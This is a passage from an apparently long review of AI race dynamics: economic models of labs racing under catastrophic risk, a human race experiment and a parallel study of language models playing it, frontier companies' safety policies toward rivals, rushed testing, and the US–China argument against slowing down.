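A common rule requires only V ≥ r, and r is 0.25% with Gan's numbers. The first threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times as high.

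| | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest accounts for 91% or 39% of the extra risk, depending on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, so removing the contest afterward contributes only 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

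The prize for winning and a lab's disregard for the harm it causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of that harm responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize. Development is far slower with either force alone than with both together.

### What goes into the numbers

Gan assumes the racing half of this comparison rather than predicting it. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and then makes the contest matter just enough for this to be their best choice. The model shows how much the contest must matter to labs if they go this fast, and how slowly the same labs would go under a common rule.

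The value of safety research comes from the same scenario, in which stricter regulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause. If labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only expose them to danger for longer, and they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

A lower starting risk changes the results considerably. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 69% of the difference in one order and 20% in the other. If the chance is below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the speed, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the 50% share. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

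The 69-month wait is also what would suit the labs, which is different from what would suit everyone. Waiting the extra 51 months reduces the value of their prize by only about 12%, while raising their chance of surviving to collect it from 25% to 94%. Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what the public would lose in a catastrophe. The model also has no foreign labs, so it can't show what happens if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't.

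Even so, the labs can reduce the risk without coming close to a halt. If a common rule could delay them by at most a year, the best such rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

### When rivals can respond

The labs in Gan's model never change their speed, but real companies can watch one another and react. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce.

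Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would pace themselves without any agreement, meaning develop AI more slowly than they could so that safety research can keep up. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that neither controls. There is no danger as long as the more capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can end both companies' profits. A company paces itself by keeping its AI at the limit as the limit rises.

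Suppose a racing company gains one unit of capability a year, while safety advances by half a unit. Each unit of capability raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both companies slow to the pace of safety progress, each loses about 10 percentage points of profit growth a year from its own slower progress but regains about 5 because its rival is slower too, for a net loss of about 5. If only one company slows down, it loses the full 10 points.

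If the risk of disaster beyond the safety line is constant, these two numbers determine the outcome:

| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safety line | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

More generally, let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α the gain in profit from a company's own progress, and β the loss from a rival's progress. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g)α. A company can "settle on" a plan if it couldn't do better by changing it while its rival's plan stays the same.

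In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows down until its rival catches up. Both can then continue safely forever if the rival is willing to pace, but if the rival always races, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies give up less by keeping to the safe speed. Pacing also has to start early enough. If AI is already far beyond the safety line, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. This is true even at a level of risk that would sustain pacing if AI were closer to the line.

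Companies use their best models internally before they release them, which makes it easier to cheat by racing in secret. If a company sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can race secretly and build up a lead throughout the delay between internal use and release. The rival keeps this lead even if the other company starts racing as soon as it finds out.

When disaster is more likely, companies can sustain pacing despite longer delays in learning about each other. With the numbers above, and with companies that discount future profits by 15% a year, the longest workable delay is about five months if the yearly rate of disaster is 5.2%, two years at 6%, and eight years at 8%. Above 10%, they can sustain pacing with any delay, but below 5% they can't sustain it however quickly they learn about each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working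 inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

### Deploying AI at an expected loss

In some models, rivals go ahead even though they expect AI to do them more harm than good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes two rivals that can both release AGI. The first to release it takes the prize if it turns out to be safe. If it doesn't, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever released it.

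Suppose AGI is worth 20 to whichever of two rivals deploys it, costs 8 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each rival. The one that deploys can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12. If it waits and the other deploys, it can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20. Deploying is therefore better than letting the other do it, although both would be better off if neither did.

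Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 10 to 35. Below 10, the prize is too small to be worth competing for, and above 35, deployment is worth the risk anyway.

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the rival that deploys can expect −192 and the one that waits can expect −200. Deploying is still better by 8, because both lose the same amount in a catastrophe. The suicide region expands to the range from 10 to 260.

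A rival that thinks its own AI is safer than its competitor's has a further reason to go first. If it thinks its own is 80% likely to be safe and its competitor's only 70%, its expected loss from waiting is 30 instead of 20 in the first example. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". It grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so the people who fear one most can have the strongest motive to race. This result is uncomfortable for companies that say they build AI because they would be more careful than others. When two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is mistaken.

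In Tan's model, sharing the prize would remove the incentive to deploy too early. With the numbers in the first example, guaranteeing the loser about 42% of the prize would be enough. A deposit that the winner forfeits for releasing uncertified AI would also work, but it would have to be twice each rival's loss from the catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit that large if the catastrophe were global ruin.

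*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the model that the Harris School of Public Policy describes, in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, too, companies may race at an expected loss, but only above a critical number of competitors. Below that number, each company expects to benefit from reaching AGI.

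| Model | Does more danger slow the race? | Do more competitors add risk? | Does one competitor's restraint help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Not studied | Usually | Rivals can't respond |
| Gan | Yes, if waiting makes AI safer | Yes | Partly |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes | Only two companies | Yes, if the rival is willing to pace |
| Tan | No | No change | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies may race at a loss | Yes | Yes, if it is credible |

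### Does more danger slow the race?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether greater danger deters racing. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe deters nobody, while Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger makes unconditional racing irrational.

Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, so it cancels out. The comparison changes if, when one side waits, the other deploys only with probability q and otherwise nobody does. In the first example, the expected loss from waiting is then 20 × q, so deploying at an expected loss of 12 makes sense only if q is above 60%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, q has to be above 96%. Greater danger therefore deters a competitor from deploying, unless the other side is almost certain to deploy.

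Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing two stages. The model by Abraham and colleagues, in which high risks can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, applies before a race begins. Tan's model applies once the race is under way and each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That fairly describes the last days before a deployment if the rivals can't communicate, but it is much less convincing for a competition that lasts years, in which each side can see whether the other is slowing down.

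Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can deploy a product now or test it first. When the product is unlikely to be dangerous, the companies may rush to deploy it. When the danger is greater, each may hold back, hoping the other will try it first, even if they would jointly profit from both deploying. When the danger is greater still, neither deploys early. Competition can therefore make companies too cautious as well as too reckless, judged by their joint profits.

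This result depends on companies being able to withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, so that a company can learn from its rival's mistake. That would be impossible if the first mistake were fatal to everyone.

Gan's model adds the condition that danger slows a lab only if waiting reduces the danger. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the risk at the original speed rises from 75% to 86%. Yet the labs put 95% of their computing power into research rather than slowing down, because a month of waiting now reduces the danger too little.

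Labs also race faster if safety research becomes more productive, because waiting would then remove less danger. A 25% improvement would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. They respond the same way if each is forced to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. This is why Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits, to have little effect on speed.

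### Do more competitors make it worse?

The models agree much more about the effect of the number of competitors. In Gan's baseline, two labs put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. With more labs, each has more rivals to win the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total harm.

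These figures assume that the danger from each lab shrinks as the number of labs grows, so the total would stay the same if no lab changed speed. If each lab instead creates a fixed amount of danger, adding labs can make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get the same answer for a different reason. They hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more companies. Each company then spends a larger part of its share on speed and a smaller part on safety.

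They also find that giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous. When there are few companies, each has a lot to lose and spends some of the extra resources on safety, but when there are many, the extra resources add to the risk. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, restricting computing power can therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. A cautious public project could make the race safer, even though it would add a competitor, because private companies would respond by being more careful.

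This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models all assume that being first is valuable and speed is dangerous. Under those assumptions, adding a competitor naturally tends to make things worse. A model in which companies learned from one another's safety research might give a different answer. The models also leave out other reasons to want several AI companies, such as lower prices and less concentrated power.

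### What one competitor can achieve by slowing down

Suppose one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to 0.06%, the share it would choose under a common rule. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained lab itself. If the other labs hadn't reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because Gan assumes each lab creates a third of the danger. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the last four percentage points.

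In the model, rivals don't always slow down when one lab drops back. They have a reason to, because they are now more likely to win the prize and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. But they also have fewer serious competitors, so an extra month's lead improves their chances by more than before, which encourages them to speed up. The first effect is stronger if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep without winning. In Gan's baseline, the two effects exactly cancel out for small changes in speed.

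In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable AI creates danger, so restraint by the company in second place does not directly reduce it. If the leader slows down, everyone is safer until the rival overtakes it. After that, safety depends on whether the rival is willing to slow down too. In Tan's model, restraint by one side achieves nothing because the other deploys an AI that is just as dangerous.

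So a company deciding whether to slow down needs to know where the danger comes from. If every advanced AI project could cause a catastrophe on its own, stopping one of them helps even if rivals don't follow. If the danger comes only from whoever is furthest ahead, dropping out achieves little unless others do the same.

In Gan's model, however, no company would keep a voluntary promise to follow the common rule, because once every company has slowed down, each can gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the fear of starting another race can be enough to stop companies from speeding up, because the others can see a broken promise and respond.

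### What rivals know about one another

Knowing more about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helps companies pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's, because the two models let competitors do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams learn how skilled their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once, so those in a close contest can respond only by cutting it. Fudenberg and Koh's companies see what their rivals are doing and still have time to respond, which makes cheating less attractive.

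*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, shows that even this kind of transparency can do harm. In its model, two companies develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they will go. At that limit, a company knows that its rival will stop as soon as it does.

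If the news travels slowly, both competitors may continue until disaster is certain. If it travels somewhat faster, they eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so both go past the limit while they wait.

The companies may also suspect that their rival is reckless and will never stop. If they trust each other very little, they race to disaster. If they trust each other a great deal, two reasonable companies almost always stop. At levels of trust in between, both outcomes are possible, and improving transparency can at first make an early stop harder to achieve, because a company that will soon find out what its rival does loses little by waiting instead of stopping first. Stopping first becomes safe only when the companies learn of each other's actions quickly enough.

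This problem arises because stopping is permanent. In the September model a company can restart whenever it likes, so it risks much less by slowing down first. Real companies are probably closer to the September model, since they can resume training after a pause. But a company that had dismissed its researchers or sold its chips might find it hard to catch up.

Gan considers much more radical openness, in which every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, so there is no contest. Each lab's research also makes everyone's AI more capable and more dangerous, so a lab that speeds up bears its full share of the consequences. The labs slow down to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone having to enforce one.

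Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal because companies publish their models after a delay, which gives them a head start, and keep some research to themselves. Gan also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is an AI that escapes its developers' control, so the result doesn't cover people deliberately using published findings to cause harm.

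## What people and companies do when they race

The formal models show how rational competitors would act if certain assumptions held. Researchers have much less evidence on how real competitors act, because they can't run experiments on frontier developers. They can instead have ordinary people compete for money in a small race, and look at what the companies have promised and done.

### A race between strangers

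For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a website where anyone can take part in paid studies. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with a stranger's for "technological supremacy". The main analysis came out in July and covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player one step forward and Unsafe moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points each round. Two Safe players earn 1 point each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If the players choose differently, the Unsafe one earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share the prize. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20% chance of being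 the last.

The danger is a setback that wipes out everything a player has earned in the race:

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner, or both players in a tie, can suffer a setback.

Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, the best response to a very careful rival is to be slightly less careful. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 points. Choosing Unsafe every time against the same opponent would bring only about 12.

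Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk to predict their choices. But after the first round, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by offering six gambles before the race, didn't predict their choices.

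The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main analysis, which accounts for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and their makeup differed, with about 69% of the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

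### How strong is the evidence on falling behind?

When the data didn't support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and reported that people who were behind took more risks than people who were ahead. These findings are exploratory, meaning they came from searching the data afterwards, so the usual significance tests are too likely to count chance patterns as real effects.

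The result about opponents is the stronger of the two. In one version of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. The pattern appears in every version of the main analysis that includes the opponent's last move, but it is weaker in the method the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. With that method, the p-value (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none) is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the link may therefore reflect differences between reckless pairs and careful ones.

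The result about falling behind is fragile, and "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development" is too strong a title for it. The p-value is 0.048 if the analysis includes each player's first choice and 0.113 if it doesn't. The result also applies only to rounds that follow a Safe choice by both players, when each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate reverses, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because Unsafe choices move players forward, so habitually reckless players tend to be in front.

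The rules may also explain why people who are behind take risks. Losers can't suffer a setback, and Unsafe pays more in every round, so a player who is sure to lose has no reason to choose Safe. Some participants may have worked this out. A company that expected to lose an AI race would still have a reason to act safely if a catastrophe would ruin the losers too.

More importantly, everyone in the experiment was racing, and everyone read the same wording apart from the maximum risk. Without a group that developed the technology alone under the same risks, or one that read different wording, the experiment can't show that competition or talk of a race made people more reckless. It does show that people who are already racing often respond to each other, and that a large increase in the risk to themselves did little to slow them down. The participants were 28 on average and played for a few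 pounds, so even these findings may not carry over to executives with billions of dollars at stake.

The researchers also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. With standard settings, the simulation predicts 98% Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Real people played almost the same way at both risk levels. The simulation matches their behavior only if strategies spread almost at random, so it is a weak explanation of that behavior.

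### Older experiments on contests

The idea that people who are behind take more risks is much older than AI. Suppose a leader has 10 points, a follower has 8, and one round is left. A safe move adds 1 point, while a risky one adds or subtracts 4 with equal probability. The risky move is worse on average, but if the leader plays safe, it is the follower's only way to win and works half the time.

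Reviewing earlier work, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in laboratory tournaments tend to take more risks when they have little chance of winning, when a gamble can improve their standing, and when the winner takes most of the reward. The results also depend on the rules, on gender and on whether people won or lost earlier contests.

The leader in a race sometimes takes risks. Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka, who ran a two-person tournament in 2010, showed that a leader can protect its position by copying the follower's gamble if the two gambles tend to succeed or fail together. This could apply to two AI companies trying the same risky research method, because if the method fails for both, the leader is still ahead.

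Outside the laboratory, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt. Athletes just behind the leaders took more risks than the leaders, but those much further down took fewer. A rival who still has a realistic chance may therefore take more risks than one who has fallen far behind.

### Language models in the same race

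In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
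| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single strong one |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

(The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.)

The models differed from one another far more than the human groups' averages did. Some models also responded to the level of risk, which people had largely ignored. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

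Individual models were much more uniform than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them. GPT-5-nano played 95% of its games in three of the patterns, and Claude Opus 5 played all of its games in two. A model can also match people's average and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its opponent's last choice was a very weak predictor of what it would do next.

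Models chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive loved risk than when told that the executive avoided it. If a company delegated decisions like these to a model, the model's choices would largely reflect the attitude to risk in its instructions.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. When the researchers told the same game as eight different stories, Qwen's share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. It was zero in the story about a technology race. This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to testing race talk, but Qwen often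 lost track of the game, so its choices are weak evidence of how people would respond.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, contrary to what most of the formal models would predict. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

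### What companies have promised to do about rivals

AI companies don't publish each choice they make as they race, but several have said in their safety policies how they would respond to a less careful rival. These policies are voluntary promises about the protections a dangerous model needs before the company trains or releases it.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework policy in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said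 the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

Anthropic made the biggest change. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead",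 according to Semafor.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

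Anthropic made two conditional promises to delay developing AI that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at this level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them.

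| Company and policy | If a close rival is less careful | If rivals are just as careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower its requirements, but must announce it | Keeps its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May not adopt the planned safeguards | Expects to adopt them |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No promise to delay | Delays until it matches them |

All three policies resemble the strategy of a cautious player in a stag hunt, who holds back only if the others do. They offer the least protection when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is also when the pressure to hurry is strongest. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals also requires strong evidence about every one of them, so a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. The company says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In April, Anthropic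 (2026) clarified that it remains free to do so.

The promise Anthropic gave up in February was never unconditional, because its earlier policies already allowed it to revise key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. But many people, including some of its own employees, had treated the promise as binding. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to break them openly than silently.

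This is the clearest documented case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and citing competition as a reason, though it concerns a promise rather than a model release. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

### Shorter tests and delayed releases

Companies have also reportedly cut their safety tests short. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date in May. Some employees said the company had failed the first test of its promise to make AI safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful. It announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference.

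In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People close to the company blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The Decoder noted that these reports came out shortly before OpenAI added the clause about competitors to its policy.

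Google is a better comparison, because a rival's release changed its situation suddenly. It had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but hadn't released them widely, partly because it worried about errors and its reputation. In January 2023, the New York Times reported on a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public two months later. Its technology hadn't changed much in those months, so it is hard to explain the timing without competition.

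Anthropic had a version of Claude, its first chatbot, ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made the delay much less useful.

Companies have also delayed releases when rivals were active. OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months in 2019, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text. In July 2025, it postponed its first downloadable model in years to run more safety tests, and released it in August. Testing before release is especially important for such a model, because nobody can recall it once others have downloaded its weights.

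On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to deal with safety and security concerns. It moved more than 100 employees to safety work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even six weeks "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

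No rule or agreement required Anthropic to pause the release of its next model. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so the pause doesn't seem to have frightened investors. One day's share price is weak evidence, because investors may have expected a longer delay or reacted to something else. But the episode makes it harder to argue that competition leaves a leading company no choice.

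Neither set of cases shows how common such behaviour is. Employees are more likely to talk to journalists about a rushed test than about an ordinary one, while companies like to announce delays that make them look responsible. Nobody outside the companies has a full list of how long each model spent in testing.

### Competition or something else?

Even without rivals in 2024, OpenAI would have wanted revenue from GPT-4o as soon as possible, and its engineers would have found ways to automate tests. Like any company, it also can't lose more than it owns, so its financial incentive to prevent a disaster stops growing once the disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies' drive to survive probably adds to the effect of competition and makes them even less careful about rare, extreme risks.

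Some explanations for weakening safety rules don't mention rivals. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between its routine evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. In May 2025, it excluded some insiders from the threats its stricter security standard had to protect against, arguing that they posed little of the risk in question. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The technical argument may be right, but a company in a hurry to launch would have had an incentive to accept it.

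Companies' own explanations are limited evidence because blaming rivals sounds better than admitting to wanting money. Blaming competition also supports Anthropic's case for regulation, since rules that bind everybody would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic had other reasons to rewrite its policy, too. It had found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid", which would have been a problem even without competitors.

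Competition can also make companies safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change what competitors do, so claims about the effect of competition need evidence in each case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he agrees that the race to the bottom is "very real".

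To separate the causes of shorter testing, researchers would need to know how long a company tested each model, how large an advance the model was, how much of the testing was automatic and whether a rival was about to release something similar. Suppose average testing time fell from 60 days to 40 for models without a close rival, and from 60 to 20 for models with one. Automation and other general changes could explain the 20-day fall that both groups share. The additional 20-day fall for models with a close rival would be a rough estimate of the effect of competition, as long as the two groups were otherwise alike.

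Days of testing are an imperfect measure, since a good automated test may find more in an hour than a person finds in a week. The number of serious problems found only after release would be a better measure. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could collect both. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but a comparison would need records from several companies, including some that were not in a hurry.

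The laboratory version would be much easier. Researchers could give some people a rival and have others develop the same technology alone, with the same rewards and risks for each choice. They could also tell half of each group that the task is a race and the rest that it is an ordinary business project. This would show how much of the risk-taking comes from having a rival and how much from hearing the word "race".

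## The argument that slowing down hands victory to a rival

AI companies have made some of their safety promises depend on what their competitors do. Governments reason in the same way about whole countries, and this has become the standard objection to slowing AI down. For the United States and China, the full argument is:

1. China will keep developing AI as fast as it can, whatever the United States does.
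2. The first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage.
3. If the United States slows down, it will lose its lead.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that comes with speed.
5. So the United States should not slow down.

Someone who accepts the first four statements has a strong reason to accept the fifth. A critic needs to find only one weak step. But most of the steps are matters of degree, so the argument can work against a complete stop and fail against a long slowdown, or the other way round.

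### The strongest statements of the case

The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series. He compares the advantage of having superintelligence to that of the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, who had much better technology and destroyed the Iraqi army with few losses of their own. He also argues that racing now makes caution possible later, because a country that is two years ahead can use part of its lead to make AI safe, while one that is two months ahead has too little time to spare.

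Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would then use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until most of the world had reason to join. A temporary lead would be enough if the coalition used it well.

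The Trump administration worries much less about accidents. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

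Some people also think speed could make the world more stable. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues this in *Racing toward clarity*, an essay in a 2025 RAND collection. Rendall and colleagues, who criticize racing, list ways AGI might reduce conflict. It could help monitor arms control agreements, make fewer of the mistakes that lead human leaders into wars, and allow countries to make promises they can't break. If those benefits are real, delaying AGI would postpone them, even if China were not a rival.

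### Would China continue regardless?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would keep going, and that he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop. Each side also lacks a proven way to check that the other has slowed down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) calls the science of verification "nascent".

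China will almost certainly continue to develop AI, but not necessarily at the same speed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. The paper argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

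Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that countries will look after their own interests, but argue that cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people expect from racing, with much less danger. However, cooperation requires willing rivals. Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down in September 2026, although Leicht and Singer think its position may change as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. The warning about an intelligence explosion in *Qiushi* two months later is a small sign of such a change.

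### Would the advantage last?

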